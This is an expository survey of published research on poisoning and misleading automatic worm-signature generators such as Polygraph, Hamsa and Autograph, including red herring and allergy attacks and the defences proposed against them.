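Perdisci and colleagues contrasted the 50% noise in their attack with the 80% that Polygraph was supposed to tolerate. The 80% limit applied only to Bayes signatures, and came from the rule that a token must occur in 20% of the pool. A defender could lower the 20% threshold to tolerate more ordinary noise, but this wouldn't stop the new attack, which leaves the worm's invariants in half the pool and works by raising the scores of legitimate traffic. The contrast is greater for the other two signature types,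 which had survived 91% ordinary noise but failed in 40% to 73% of runs with 50% crafted noise. The clustering can set ordinary noise aside because it has little in common with any worm flow, but each fake flow matches its worm flow more closely than other worm flows do.

All these tests used one exploit, and its only rare invariant was two bytes long. A worm with longer invariants would need longer random strings in its fakes. The pools also lacked the ordinary noise and other worms that a real pool would probably contain. The paper reports finding 87 candidate strings in traffic from another protocol, NetBIOS, which many Windows worms used, but it doesn't test an attack with them. It also argues that a different generator, Nemean, would fail because it groups flows by request type and byte frequencies, which a fake can copy from its worm. This argument is based on Nemean's published description,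 not an experiment.

Kong and colleagues later repeated the attack with a different worm and a much larger pool of 400 worms and 400 fakes. Polygraph was accurate without the fakes, but with them its signatures missed more than 20% of new attacks. So did those of Hamsa, a newer generator of the same kind. False positives stayed below 1% because both systems reject signatures that exceed that rate. This confirms that one fake per worm can do serious damage, though the signatures still caught many attacks.

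### Defences

Perdisci and colleagues considered filtering out flows that contain the fragments used against the Bayes signature. The defender would have to guess which strings the attacker had chosen and how to split them into the same fragments. Perdisci and colleagues had found about 300 candidate strings in a small sample of traffic, and a worm could switch between them as it spread. Checking for every fragment of every candidate would be slow, and the filter could also remove flows or tokens that Polygraph needed for a good signature.

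Another option is for Polygraph to count each byte only once, so that bytes matched by one token can't contribute to another. The fragments of "shockwave-flash" overlap heavily, so a request containing it would score far less than 15.6. Perdisci and colleagues thought an attacker might get around this by using several strings cut into separate pieces, though this would cause fewer false positives. The scores in the printed signature suggest that the attack would be considerably harder. A legitimate request already gets the same small score as the worm for web keywords, so its fragments would have to make up the 8.47 that the address bytes contribute. No fragment scores more than 1.74, so at least five separate ones would be needed. Counting bytes once also wouldn't protect the conjunction and token-subsequence signatures, which don't use scores.

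Both measures address one way of writing the fakes, and Perdisci and colleagues suspected that there were many others. They thought the underlying fault was that fakes could enter the suspicious pool at all. Polygraph's designers had assumed that the classifier would make mistakes and relied on the learning algorithm to cope with them. Perdisci and colleagues wanted the classifier to recognise harmless flows by combining evidence from sensors, on individual machines and on the network, that analyse what a flow does.

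Some later systems tried to clean the pool before learning from it. Kong and colleagues built one that looks for working machine instructions in each flow and discards the rest. Fakes made of shuffled bytes contain almost no such instructions, and in the team's tests these fakes did not affect the system's accuracy. The method requires analysing the worm's code, which some forms of obfuscation prevent.

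In *LISABETH*, Cavallaro, Lanzi and colleagues proposed a simpler filter that passes on only a few flows from each source address. If the filter kept just one flow per address, a worm flow and its fake would rarely both reach the learner, which should stop the learner from pairing them. It would be less useful against the attack on Bayes signatures, because fakes from different machines all carry fragments of the same string. Cavallaro and colleagues switched the filter off for their poisoning tests, in which all the worm flows came from one address, so those tests provide no evidence of how well it works.

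Newsome and colleagues, who designed Polygraph, agreed that better classification would stop this attack. In *Paragraph*, they recommended running the vulnerable program under taint analysis, which tracks data from the network through the program and detects when that data takes control of it. A fake never takes control, so it would never enter the suspicious pool. The monitoring slows a server down considerably, but a defender only needs it on the machines that collect samples. Perdisci and colleagues had left such tools out of their study because most of them watched a single application and did little against worms that attacked the operating system, such as Sasser. Accurate labelling also doesn't stop an attacker from putting misleading strings in the worm itself. Newsome and colleagues showed that this was enough to defeat Polygraph without any fakes.

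## Misleading worm signatures with correctly labelled samples

Newsome and colleagues assumed for their main attacks in *Paragraph* that every flow in Polygraph's suspicious pool was a real worm. They found that a worm's author could still prevent Polygraph from producing a useful signature, or delay the signature until the worm had infected a large share of its targets.

### The delusive adversary

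Most work on polymorphic worms had looked at how a worm author might vary the bytes around the invariants to hide what the copies have in common. Newsome and colleagues considered a worm author who adds tokens that play no part in the exploit, only to mislead the learner. They called these tokens spurious features and an attacker who relies on them a delusive adversary. All the samples such an attacker supplies are correctly labelled.

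The paper lists three capabilities an attacker might have. A delusive adversary needs only to be able to alter the worm's own features. Some attackers can also poison the suspicious pool with harmless flows, as Perdisci and colleagues did, and some can poison the innocuous pool. Even a perfect classifier would admit flows written to mislead the learner to the innocuous pool if those flows were harmless.

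Newsome and colleagues used these capabilities in two kinds of attack. A red herring attack gets the learner to build a signature that depends on spurious features, which the attacker can then leave out of later copies of the worm. An inseparability attack puts features of legitimate traffic into the worm so that the learner can't find a signature that matches the worm but not legitimate traffic.

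### Randomized red herrings

Polygraph's conjunction signature matches only traffic that contains every token shared by all the worm samples. In the randomized red herring attack, the attacker chooses α spurious features, and each copy of the worm includes each feature with probability p. Some of these features will happen to occur in every sample Polygraph has collected, so they become part of the signature. Any later copy that lacks one of them evades detection.

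After s samples, the chance that a particular feature has occurred in all of them is p^s, so about αp^s spurious features enter the signature. A new copy contains all of these with probability p raised to that number. The expected false negative rate is therefore

F(s) = 1 − p^(αp^s)

If each worm copy independently includes each of 400 spurious features with probability p = 0.995, a given feature appears in all 100 samples with probability 0.995^100, or about 0.606. The signature therefore contains about 242 spurious features. A new copy has all 242 with probability 0.995^242, or about 0.30, so about 70% of new copies evade the signature.

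The choice of p involves a trade-off. If p is high, many features enter the signature, but new copies usually contain them too. If p is low, a new copy is likely to lack any given feature, but few features survive in the signature for long. For a given number of samples, the false negative rate is highest at

p = e^(−1/s)

For 100 samples, the most effective p is about 0.990, which lets 77% of worms through. The attacker has to fix p in advance, and so must decide beforehand how long the attack should last. The table gives the false negative rates that the formula predicts for 400 spurious features.

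| Samples collected | p = 0.900 | p = 0.995 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | over 99.9% | 85% | 33% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 70% | 30% |
| 200 | under 0.1% | 52% | 28% |
| 500 | under 0.1% | 15% | 22% |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | 1.3% | 14% |

Newsome and colleagues used these three values of p. They describe 0.999 as the best choice for 500 samples, but by their formula it is best for about 1,000.

They tested the attack with a real exploit for a small web server, ATPhttpd. The exploit needs 800 bytes of padding to overflow a buffer, a fixed-size area of memory. The padding can have any content, so they divided it into 400 two-byte features without lengthening the worm. Each pair of bytes held a fixed value with probability p and a random value otherwise. They trained Polygraph's conjunction learner on increasing numbers of these worms and tested each signature on 1,000 new ones. The results for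 p = 0.900 and p = 0.995 matched the formula. A worm author who wanted more features could add web headers to hold them.

Polygraph's clustering handles ordinary noise well but doesn't help against this attack. If it puts all the worms in one cluster, the signature is the same as without clustering. If it splits them, each cluster's signature may include extra spurious features that its members happen to share. Suppose one cluster shares features 1, 2 and 3, and another shares 2, 3 and 4. A merged signature would require the invariants and features 2 and 3. The two separate signatures together also require either feature 1 or feature 4, so they catch fewer worms.

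### Dropped red herrings

An attacker who can tell when a new signature comes into use can do better with the dropped red herring attack. At first, every copy of the worm contains all α spurious features, so the signature includes them all. The attacker then leaves one feature out, and the signature misses every new copy. Once Polygraph collects a sample without that feature, it issues a signature that no longer requires it, and the attacker drops another. If Polygraph updates after every sample, its signatures miss every new copy until it has collected α samples, and none after that.

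The timing doesn't have to be exact. Dropping a feature too early wastes it, but dropping it some time after the new signature comes into use does the attacker little harm. The randomized attack is still easier to carry out, because it requires no information about the defence.

Both attacks only delay learning. Each new sample can remove spurious features from the signature but cannot remove a true invariant, so Polygraph eventually generates a correct signature. This works only because Polygraph keeps its old samples. If it learned from only the latest ten samples each time, the attacker could mislead it indefinitely.

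### A simulated epidemic

How much the delay matters depends on how far the worm spreads in the meantime. Newsome and colleagues modelled a worm that picks addresses at random from all N = 2^32 possible internet addresses, of which V belong to vulnerable machines. The learner monitors L addresses, so on average it sees one worm sample for every N/L scans. If the worm has infected I machines so far, and the current signature has a false negative rate of F, the expected number of new infections before the learner's next sample is

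(V − I) × (1 − (1 − F/N)^(N/L))

The last factor is the chance that at least one of the N/L scans between two samples reaches a particular vulnerable machine and gets past the current signature. The worm's speed doesn't appear in the formula because a faster worm infects more machines per second but also gives the learner more samples per second.

The simulation had a million vulnerable machines and 1,000 monitored addresses. Until a signature starts blocking the worm, it infects about 0.1% of the remaining vulnerable machines between consecutive samples. Newsome and colleagues assumed that Polygraph needs five samples to learn a correct signature for an ordinary polymorphic worm. Such a worm infects 4,990 machines, or 0.499%, before the signature stops it (the percentage is misprinted in the paper as .0499%). A worm with dropped red herrings infects 330,000 machines, or 33%, and one with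 randomized red herrings and p = 0.999 infects 305,000.

The randomized attack does nearly as well even though its false negative rate never exceeds about a third. The rate falls so slowly that the worm keeps spreading over thousands of samples. With p = 0.900, the first signatures are almost useless, but good ones follow within about 100 samples, and the formula gives only about 40,000 infections.

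Most of the model's assumptions favour the defender. The learner recognises every worm that reaches a monitored address, uses all its samples, and instantly generates a new signature and distributes it everywhere. The worm doesn't coordinate its copies to avoid scanning the same address twice, or leave the addresses most likely to be monitored until last. Real delays would make dropped red herrings much more effective, because the attacker doesn't reveal the next missing feature until the latest signature is in place. If each update took one second, 400 features would give the worm at least 400 seconds of unhindered spread, which is a long time for a worm as fast as Slammer.

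The set-up also somewhat favours the attacker. The number of infections depends heavily on how many addresses the learner monitors, and 1,000 is a tiny part of the internet. With 10,000, the same formula gives about 39,000 infections for the dropped red herring attack, or 3.9%. The figure for this attack also assumes that the worm detects each new signature immediately.

Valizadeh and van Dijk (2019), in *On the Convergence Rates of Learning-based Signature Generation Schemes*, analysed worm outbreaks with a similar model, again assuming that signatures are generated and delivered instantly. They found that if the detection rate approaches 100% fast enough as samples accumulate, the outbreak ends after a negligible number of infections, however fast the worm scans. Red herrings work against this condition because they increase the number of samples needed to reach a given detection rate.

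### The correlated outlier attack

Polygraph's Bayes signatures resist both kinds of red herring. Spurious features raise the scores of worms that contain them, but a worm without them still gets the full score for its invariants.

This protection depends on how Polygraph sets the threshold. Polygraph uses a cap on false positives in the innocuous pool. Spurious features that never occur in legitimate traffic don't affect a threshold set this way. Setting the threshold just below the lowest-scoring worm in the suspicious pool would keep false positives to a minimum, but spurious features would then raise the threshold, and a worm that dropped one would score below it.

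The correlated outlier attack by Newsome and colleagues uses spurious features that also occur in legitimate traffic, specifically a group of tokens that tend to appear together in one uncommon type of request. Each copy of the worm contains only a fraction β of these tokens, chosen at random, but a legitimate request of that type contains all of them. Training on the worms makes Polygraph treat each token as suspicious, so the legitimate request scores higher than the worms do.

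Suppose there are ten such tokens, all found in the same 5% of legitimate requests, and each copy of the worm contains three of them. Each token then occurs in 30% of the suspicious pool and 5% of the innocuous pool, so it scores ln(0.30/0.05), or 1.79. A legitimate request with all ten scores 17.9. The worm's three spurious tokens add 5.4 to its score. If its invariants occur in 0.008% of legitimate flows, like the address bytes in the Apache worm, they add 9.4, for a total of 14.8. Any threshold that catches the worm will also block those legitimate requests.

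In general, let q be the share of innocuous flows that contain each spurious token, and w the share that contain the worm's invariants. Each token must be more common in worms than in legitimate traffic, so q must be less than β. Legitimate requests with the full group then score at least as high as the worms if

(1 − β) × α × ln(β/q) ≥ ln(1/w)

The left side is the score for the tokens that each worm leaves out, and the right side is the score for the invariants. The attack exploits the learner's assumption that tokens occur independently. All ten tokens indicate only that the request is of a certain type, but the learner counts them as ten separate pieces of evidence.

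If these requests make up 5% of traffic and the cap on false positives is 1%, Polygraph has to set the threshold above their score, and the signature misses every worm. If they make up only 0.5%, Polygraph can keep the threshold low enough to catch the worm, but the filter then blocks all of these requests too. An attacker could choose the tokens so that the filter blocks a particular kind of request. Unlike red herrings, this attack keeps working as Polygraph collects more samples of the worm, because they lead to the same scores.

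The attacker can't see the innocuous pool and has to guess how common the tokens are, but the guess can be fairly rough. With β at 30% and the Apache worm's invariants, five tokens work if each occurs in no more than about 2% of legitimate flows. The limit rises to about 8% with ten tokens and about 26% with 100. Newsome and colleagues still preferred small groups, because it is much harder to find 100 tokens that occur together.

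An attacker with access to the training pools has an easier task, because fake flows in the suspicious pool can contain the whole group of tokens. It doesn't matter whether the signature later catches these flows. If they make up half the pool, the limit for ten tokens rises from about 8% to about 19%. The fakes also reduce the score of the invariants, which now occur in only half the pool.

Poisoning the innocuous pool removes the guesswork. Polygraph's designers had anticipated that an attacker might send a worm's invariants in apparently normal traffic, so that any signature using them would cause false positives. They responded by building the pool from old traffic, recorded before the attacker was likely to know of the flaw. An attacker can get around this by inventing a set of spurious tokens, sending them in harmless flows, and including them in a worm once a suitable flaw is found.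 Because blocking the invented tokens would not harm legitimate users, the attacker must send enough of these flows to exceed the cap and make Polygraph miss the worm.

The evidence for the correlated outlier attack is weaker than for the randomized red herring. Newsome and colleagues derived the conditions for success and plotted them over a range of values, but didn't run the attack on a deployed system. Perdisci and colleagues' experiments support the basic mechanism, since fragments of "shockwave-flash" raised the scores of legitimate requests, but the experiments used fake flows and so don't show how well an attacker could do with worms alone. Newsome and colleagues expected the attack to work on spam filters too, where an attacker could, for example, fill spam with phrases from job offer letters.

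### Hamsa and LISABETH

*Hamsa*, by Li, Sanghi and colleagues, presented a newer rival to Polygraph in May 2006 and described it as provably resistant to attack. Like Polygraph, the system, also called Hamsa, produces signatures that require a set of tokens, but it adds them one at a time and stops when the signature is specific enough. At each step it considers the tokens that would keep the signature's false positive rate below a limit, and picks the one that leaves the signature matching the most flows in the suspicious pool. In one example, the limit is 20% of innocuous flows for one token, 8% for two, then 4%, 2% and 1% as more are added.

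Li and colleagues proved a bound on how many worms in the pool such a signature can miss. With the limits in the example, it misses at most 3.9% of them if 10% of the pool is noise, and at most 8.75% if 20% is. The bound holds whatever the worm's author puts in its variable part, but it assumes that the noise resembles normal traffic. Li and colleagues acknowledged that Perdisci and colleagues' fake flows could violate this assumption.

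Newsome and colleagues also pointed out that the bound covers only the worms already in the suspicious pool, and an attacker using red herrings can make later worms different. Hamsa still did much better than Polygraph in their test. With 400 spurious features, p = 0.995 and 100 samples, Hamsa's signature missed 5% of new worms, compared with 70% for Polygraph's. A signature that required about ten of the spurious features would miss 5%, whereas Polygraph's required about 242.

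Dropped red herrings are also harder to use against Hamsa. Many tokens occur in every worm, and the attacker can't predict which ones Hamsa will choose, so they don't know which to drop. An attacker who can put fake flows into the suspicious pool can influence the choice by making some spurious tokens more common than others. Newsome and colleagues estimated that n fake flows could force up to n rounds of relearning.

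In the LISABETH paper, Cavallaro and colleagues turned this idea into an attack that keeps all the true invariants out of the signature. An infected machine sends worms that contain both the invariants and a set of spurious tokens, along with fake flows that contain only spurious tokens. Because the spurious tokens occur in more suspicious flows than the invariants do, Hamsa selects them instead at every step. Some fake flows contain only the first spurious token, others the first two, and so on, which fixes the order in which Hamsa selects them.

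With 20 spurious tokens, Hamsa produced a single signature made up entirely of them. The worm could then leave them out and pass undetected every time. Hamsa also discarded the worm flows it had already analysed, so later runs couldn't correct the mistake. Using different spurious tokens on several infected machines exposes a red herring attack, because the worms then have only the true invariants in common. Cavallaro and colleagues' attack can survive this if each machine sends enough fakes to keep its own tokens more common than the invariants. But their attack needs harmless flows in the suspicious pool, so accurate labelling would prevent it.

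LISABETH, the generator that Cavallaro and colleagues proposed, tests many candidate signatures instead of making a single choice at each step. It starts with every token that is common enough in the suspicious pool and accepts any that is rare enough in legitimate traffic as a complete signature. It combines the remaining tokens in pairs, then in larger sets, and accepts each combination that is rare enough. Filling the pool with spurious tokens produces extra signatures, but LISABETH still generates one from the invariants. In tests with synthetic versions of three real worms, it always generated at least one signature per worm that contained only true invariants. The signatures' average false positive rate was about 0.1%.

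LISABETH fails if the invariants, even when combined, are too common in legitimate traffic. In the tests, it accepted only signatures that matched less than 1.875% of the innocuous pool. It also cannot identify which signatures come from the attacker's tokens, so the filter uses them all, and each may block a small share of legitimate traffic.

### Working out which bytes matter

Newsome and colleagues doubted that learners could produce reliable signatures from byte patterns alone. They favoured semantic analysis, which runs the vulnerable program, monitors how the worm takes it over and identifies which parts of the request made this possible. Taint analysis can confirm that a flow is a worm, but a learner that then compares whole flows will still pick up spurious features. Semantic analysis ignores these features because changing them has no effect on the exploit. In the ATPhttpd worm,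 for example, it could show that the padding must be long enough to overflow the buffer and that its content is irrelevant.

Like taint analysis, semantic analysis needs a machine that runs the vulnerable program, so it is harder to deploy than a monitor at a network gateway. Hamsa's designers argued that a worm reaches few machines early in an outbreak, so a single monitored machine is unlikely to receive it in time. Far more traffic passes through a gateway, but a monitor there can't observe what the traffic does to a program.

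*Network-based and Attack-resilient Length Signature Generation for Zero-day Polymorphic Worms*, by Li, Wang and colleagues, describes LESG, a generator meant to provide some of the benefits of semantic analysis at a gateway. LESG splits each message into the fields that its protocol defines and learns which field is unusually long in worms. A signature consists of a field and a maximum length. An attacker whose worm overflows a buffer can fill the field with any bytes but can't make it shorter than the buffer, so two-byte spurious features don't help the attacker. LESG can't produce signatures for worms that exploit other kinds of flaw, but Li, Wang and colleagues cited a report that more than 75% of vulnerabilities were based on buffer overflows.

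### Limits on every pattern-based learner

Newsome and colleagues had defeated particular algorithms, but it was still unclear whether another algorithm could resist such attacks. In *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries* (2008), Venkataraman, Blum and Song proved that any algorithm that learns from byte patterns must make a certain number of mistakes if the attacker can find suitable spurious tokens.

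They assume that the true signature is a set of n tokens, all of which a worm must contain. For each of these, the attacker has found lookalikes, tokens that the learner has no more reason to reject than the real one. Each true token and its lookalikes form what they call a reflecting set, of size r. The learner has to find the true signature among r^n possible ones. It receives one sample at a time, predicts whether the sample is a worm, and then learns the right answer. For any deterministic algorithm, there is a sequence of samples that forces at least

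n log r

mistakes. An algorithm that makes random choices can at best halve this number on average.

The logarithm comes from repeated halving. Suppose a sample contains all but one of the true tokens, plus half the candidates for the last one. It is a worm if the last true token is in that half. The learner can't tell whether it is, so either prediction could be wrong, and each mistake rules out only half the remaining candidates. Narrowing 64 candidates to one this way takes six mistakes per token.

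The bounds are much higher for a learner that may make only one kind of mistake. A learner that must never block legitimate traffic can be forced to miss n(r − 1) worms, and one that must never miss a worm can be forced to make r^n − 1 false positives. Suppose a worm has five invariants (n = 5) and its author adds 80 spurious lookalike tokens for each, so that every reflecting set has 81 members (r = 81). The general bound is then 32 mistakes, but a learner that allows no false positives can be forced to miss at least 400 worms, and one that allows no false negatives can be forced to block about 3.5 billion harmless samples.

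Polygraph's conjunction learner also needed 400 samples to recover from 400 dropped red herrings. It keeps a token until a worm sample arrives without it, which makes false positives very unlikely but lets the attacker use every spurious token in turn. A learner that allowed some risk of false positives could recover much sooner. Venkataraman and colleagues noted that Winnow, an older algorithm that adjusts the weight of each token after a mistake, can keep its errors to about n(log r + log n), which is close to the minimum. *Paragraph* had already suggested investigating Winnow. If a learner made only 32 mistakes and all of them were missed worms, the worm in the earlier simulation would infect about 31,000 machines instead of 330,000.

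The theorem therefore sets a minimum delay but doesn't rule out learning. The learner eventually finds the right signature because the true tokens stay the same and it learns from every mistake. Venkataraman and colleagues assume that every label is correct, so the bounds apply even to defenders who use taint analysis. The attacker has to know which features the algorithm uses but not how the defender has tuned it. Mainly, the attacker needs a supply of good lookalikes. Venkataraman and colleagues thought attackers could probably find them for any algorithm that relies on traffic statistics, because network traffic contains so many rare patterns.

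The bounds are lower for worms whose invariants rarely occur together in legitimate traffic, because the learner can use any signature that separates worms from the traffic that actually occurs, even if it isn't the exact one. If no more than half of the invariants ever appear together in normal traffic, the bound falls from n log r to log r for learners that add up weighted evidence, which are a common class. For the worm with five invariants and 400 spurious tokens, that is about six mistakes instead of 32.

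## Allergy attacks: signatures that block legitimate traffic

Most of the attacks on Polygraph were meant to let a worm through, although the correlated outlier attack could also make the filter block certain legitimate requests. An attacker who only wants to block legitimate requests doesn't need a worm. In *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, Chung and Mok (2006) used Autograph to show how an attacker can make a signature generator produce filters that block ordinary requests to the network it protects. They called this an allergy attack, which is an availability attack in the Berkeley group's terms.

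### How Autograph writes a signature

Autograph fills its suspicious pool with successful connections from machines it has marked as port scanners. To find what these flows have in common, it cuts each one into blocks. It slides a window a few bytes wide along the flow, computes a number from the bytes in the window, and ends a block wherever that number matches a preset value. Because the content determines the cuts, inserting a byte into a worm changes the blocks near that byte and leaves the rest unchanged. Autograph also sets a minimum and maximum block length.

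Autograph then counts how many suspicious flows contain each block. It makes the most common block a signature and sets aside the flows that contain it. It repeats this with the remaining flows until the signatures cover a chosen share of the suspicious flows, such as 95%. Each signature applies only to traffic for the same port as the flows it came from, such as the port for web requests.

Autograph has two rules meant to prevent false positives. It ignores blocks that came from only one source address, because these often turned out to be from a misconfigured but harmless machine. It also discards any signature that is part of a string on a blacklist, which an administrator compiles during a training period.

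This worked well on ordinary traffic. In a 24-hour recording from a research institute in Berkeley, about 5% of the suspicious flows were harmless. When Kim and Karp set the coverage between 90% and 94.8%, the signatures matched every known worm flow and no legitimate ones.

### From a web request to a filter

Suppose an online shop takes orders through a page called /orders/new.html. A customer's browser requests the page with a few hundred bytes of text, which start with "GET /orders/new.html" and continue with headers that name the site and the browser. An attacker who wants to stop the orders needs two machines, because Autograph ignores blocks of text that come from only one source.

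Each of the attacker's two machines tries to connect to addresses on the shop's network where nothing answers, until Autograph marks it as a scanner. It then connects to the real web server and sends the customer's request, unchanged, 50 times. If the suspicious pool also holds five stray flows, the attacker's request makes up 100 of 105 flows, or just over 95%, so any block of that request covers enough of the pool to serve as the only signature. If Autograph picks the block with the page's name, the filter stops all orders. If it picks a block from the browser's header, the filter shuts out everyone who uses that browser.

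Singh and colleagues had already warned that attackers might set off a worm defence on purpose to block legitimate traffic. Kim and Karp also knew that an attacker could forge scans from someone else's address, which would put that person's traffic in the suspicious pool. They proposed replying to each scan and counting only sources that answered correctly. This doesn't stop an allergy attack, because the attacker's machines use their own addresses and can answer.

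The blacklist is a bigger obstacle, but Chung and Mok found a way to evade it. Suppose the minimum block length is eight characters, and the blacklist contains two neighbouring blocks of a request, "GET /news/to" and "day.html". Sending the whole request would only produce the same two blocks, so the attacker sends the fragment "/today.html" instead. The cut after "to" now comes after three characters, too early to end a block, so Autograph continues to the next cut. The resulting block, "/today.html", isn't part of either blacklisted string, but it matches the original request.

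The attacker doesn't know where the request is cut, so they have to try many random fragments. Blacklisting the whole request as one string would prevent this attack, since any signature that matched the request would then be part of a blacklisted string. But the administrator would have to list every request worth protecting, in every form that different browsers send it.

### The experiment on Autograph

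Chung and Mok targeted Internet Explorer's requests for three pages on their department's website at the University of Texas at Austin. They blacklisted every block that Autograph produced from these requests and from requests for five related pages. In each attack round, two machines each sent the same 30 random fragments of the target request, using 50 connections per fragment, for a total of 3,000 connections.

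The researchers ran ten rounds for each combination of fragment length and Autograph settings. Whenever the fragments were at least as long as the minimum block, at least eight of the ten rounds produced a signature that would block the target page. Fragments of 80 to 160 bytes worked for all the settings they considered reasonable. Many of the signatures would have blocked every request from Internet Explorer but mostly would not have affected other browsers.

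Chung and Mok recorded the attack traffic and fed it to Autograph offline, so the suspicious pool held nothing else. On a real network, the pool would also hold flows from other scanners and worms, and Autograph could draw its signatures from those instead. Chung and Mok expected to overcome this by using 20 machines, each making 200 connections per fragment, which would put 4,000 copies of each fragment in the pool.

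### Why the attack works

Chung and Mok traced the vulnerability to "semantic-free signature generation." Autograph looks for bytes that suspicious flows share, but discards the context that would show whether those bytes help to take over a machine or are just part of a normal request.

They also named two features that make a vulnerable system easier to exploit. One is an error-prone detector, which lets harmless traffic into the pool. The other is detecting a worm with one kind of evidence and filtering it with another, unrelated kind. Autograph, for example, identifies a suspicious source by its scanning but builds the signature from the content of its later connections, which can be completely ordinary.

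Chung and Mok judged several other systems vulnerable, based on published descriptions. Honeycomb looks for the longest string shared by traffic flows to its honeypot, so an attacker can send the target request to random addresses until enough copies reach the honeypot. Singh and colleagues' EarlyBird looks for 40-byte strings sent between many different addresses, by default 30 sources and 30 destinations. Chung and Mok thought an attacker could forge the source addresses. Another system recognised worms by the structure of their program code. It couldn't block web requests, but an attacker could make it block downloads of security patches or worm removal tools.

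Reliable detection alone doesn't prevent allergy attacks. TaintCheck was an early taint analysis tool. Its designers suggested using three bytes of the address that an exploit writes into memory as a signature. An attacker can send a modified exploit that instead writes three bytes found in a legitimate request. TaintCheck correctly reports an attack, but the resulting signature also blocks the legitimate request because it contains the same bytes.

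FLIPS, a system for protecting web servers, also detects injected code without false positives. It compares the first kilobyte of that code with recent requests that looked unusual and turns the most similar one into a signature. Chung and Mok designed a two-request attack. The first request is a copy of a 475-byte legitimate request with 100 bytes of rare characters added to make it look unusual. The second is a real exploit that carries a copy of the first request in place of its code. FLIPS measures similarity as twice the length of the longest shared string, divided by the combined length of the two texts. The first request scores about 2 × 575/(575 + 1,000), or 0.73, more than the longer exploit request, so it becomes the signature. The legitimate request then scores 2 × 475/(475 + 575), or 0.90, against this signature, and FLIPS blocks it when a customer sends it.

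Vigilante was the only system judged safe from allergy attacks. It replays each attack in an isolated environment, records how the program processes it, and works out what conditions an input must meet to have the same effect. It then builds a filter that blocks inputs meeting those conditions. Normal requests don't meet them, so the filter lets them through.

### Checking signatures against normal traffic

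An obvious defence is to test each new signature on a corpus of recorded normal traffic and reject any that match too much of it. Polygraph and Hamsa already did this with their innocuous pools. In 2006, Chung and Mok objected that this was slow, since Polygraph could take up to ten minutes to generate signatures with a corpus of five days' web traffic. Their *Advanced Allergy Attacks* (2007) argued that the defence would fail even without this delay. A corpus contains only past traffic, and a system has to tolerate a few matches because even a carefully chosen corpus may contain some hostile flows. The paper describes an attack on each weakness.

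To compare attacks, the authors estimated the chance that a visitor to a website would click on a link to a blocked page. They adapted PageRank, Google's method of judging a page's importance by the links that lead to it. In their model, a visitor starts at the front page and follows a random link with probability 0.85 or leaves with probability 0.15, then does the same on each new page. The visit also ends on reaching a blocked page. The result, which they called the broken link probability, is

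BLP = Σ 0.85 × PR(j)/L(j)

where the sum runs over every link from an available page j to a blocked page, PR(j) is the expected number of times a visitor sees page j, and L(j) is the number of pages it links to.

Suppose the front page links to ten pages and the attacker blocks two of them. The chance of hitting a blocked page on the first click is 0.85 × 2/10, or 17%. Each of the other eight pages gets 0.085 visits on average. If each links to five pages, one of them blocked, the second click adds 8 × 0.085 × 0.85/5, or about 12%. The total is 29% if no other links lead to blocked pages or back to earlier ones.

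The same figure also estimates the share of recorded visits that a signature would match, and so whether the signature would pass the corpus check. The figure only roughly indicates real disruption, because the model treats all links on a page as equally popular.

### Blocking tomorrow's pages

One attack, which Chung and Mok called type II, creates signatures for traffic that doesn't exist yet. The addresses of CNN's news pages included the date, so a signature for "/02/24/" would block pages published on 24 February. A corpus recorded before that day would contain almost no matches. Chung and Mok mapped the links on CNN's site twice a day from 16 February to 9 March 2007. No such signature had a broken link probability above 0.00015% before its date, far below the 1% limit that Hamsa used. On the date itself, the probability was at least 6% by 9 a.m. On weekdays it reached as much as 12%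 by then and 20% by noon.

An old corpus makes the attack stronger because the attacker can also block pages that appeared after the corpus was recorded. With a week-old corpus, seven signatures, one for each day, gave a visitor a 25% to 30% chance of hitting a blocked page, and they took effect immediately. Seven signatures could block nearly everything at Amazon, whose site gave each browser a cookie, a small piece of text sent back with every request, containing the day of the visitor's last session. The cookie expired after a week, so a corpus older than that would include none of the values in current use.

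Polygraph's designers chose old traffic to keep attackers from poisoning the corpus. Hamsa's designers preferred to sample traffic over a long period, but a long sampling period also helps the allergy attack. For example, a date that appears in 20% of one day's traffic and almost none of the previous 30 days' traffic matches only about 0.65% of the 31-day corpus.

### Many signatures that each block a little

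The other attack, type III, needs no prediction. The attacker creates many signatures, each matching too little traffic to exceed the limit. This works if normal traffic is varied enough to divide into small parts. Most pages on CNN's site each received only a small share of visits, so Chung and Mok chose ten-byte strings from the addresses of these pages, each string with a broken link probability below 1%. Together, 50 of these signatures gave a visitor more than a 25% chance of hitting a blocked page, and 100 raised it to about 60%.

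Google gave each browser a cookie with a random-looking identifier of 16 hexadecimal digits. The first two digits have 256 possible values, and each value appeared in 0.33% to 0.47% of cookies in samples of 100,000. A signature matching any one value would pass a 1% limit, but all 256 signatures together would block almost all traffic to Google.

An attacker could also target particular searches. According to the web analytics company Hitwise, the most popular search term in early 2007, "myspace", accounted for only 1.07% of searches, and the second most popular for 0.64%. Searches for the US presidential candidates Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton each made up less than 0.01%, so a signature that blocked all searches for one of them would easily pass the check.

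### Tests on Polygraph and Hamsa

Chung and Mok tested the attacks on CNN's dates, CNN's less popular pages and Google's identifiers against Polygraph and their own version of Hamsa. For CNN, they simulated 50,000 visits as the corpus and another 150,000 to measure the damage. Both systems accepted the attackers' signatures. The signatures for dates blocked almost exactly the predicted share of visits. Those for less popular pages blocked up to about 6 percentage points less than predicted. Those for Google's identifiers blocked every request in the test.

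Hamsa and two of Polygraph's learners produced all the signatures in a single run. Polygraph's Bayes learner limits the total false positives from each run, so the attacks that used many signatures took around 100 runs or more. Chung and Mok estimated that the 50 most damaging signatures against CNN would take about eight hours at one run every ten minutes.

These tests show that a corpus doesn't filter out such signatures, but they don't show how easily an attacker could get the systems to generate them. The researchers put the attack strings directly into the suspicious pool, bypassing the systems' initial classifiers. They also removed Hamsa's rule that a token must appear in at least 15% of suspicious flows. With that rule, they expected the attack to need several runs, each producing six signatures.

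### Defences and the time they take

Keeping the corpus fresh limits the attack on dates to one day's pages, but makes it easier for a worm's author to plant invariants in the corpus just before an outbreak. Lowering the limit on false positives to 0.01% involves a similar trade-off. The attack on CNN's less popular pages would then need more than 1,000 signatures to achieve a broken link probability of even 2%, and blocking all of Google's identifiers, if they were evenly spread, would take four digits and 65,536 signatures. But a worm's author could get a genuine signature rejected by planting its tokens in one flow in 10,000, instead of one in 100.

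Systems such as Vigilante address the cause of allergy attacks by confirming each exploit on the machine it targets. Generating a signature this way takes longer because the system has to analyse how a program processes the attack. The monitoring can be too demanding for older machines, and a network with both Windows and Linux needs a separate detector for each.

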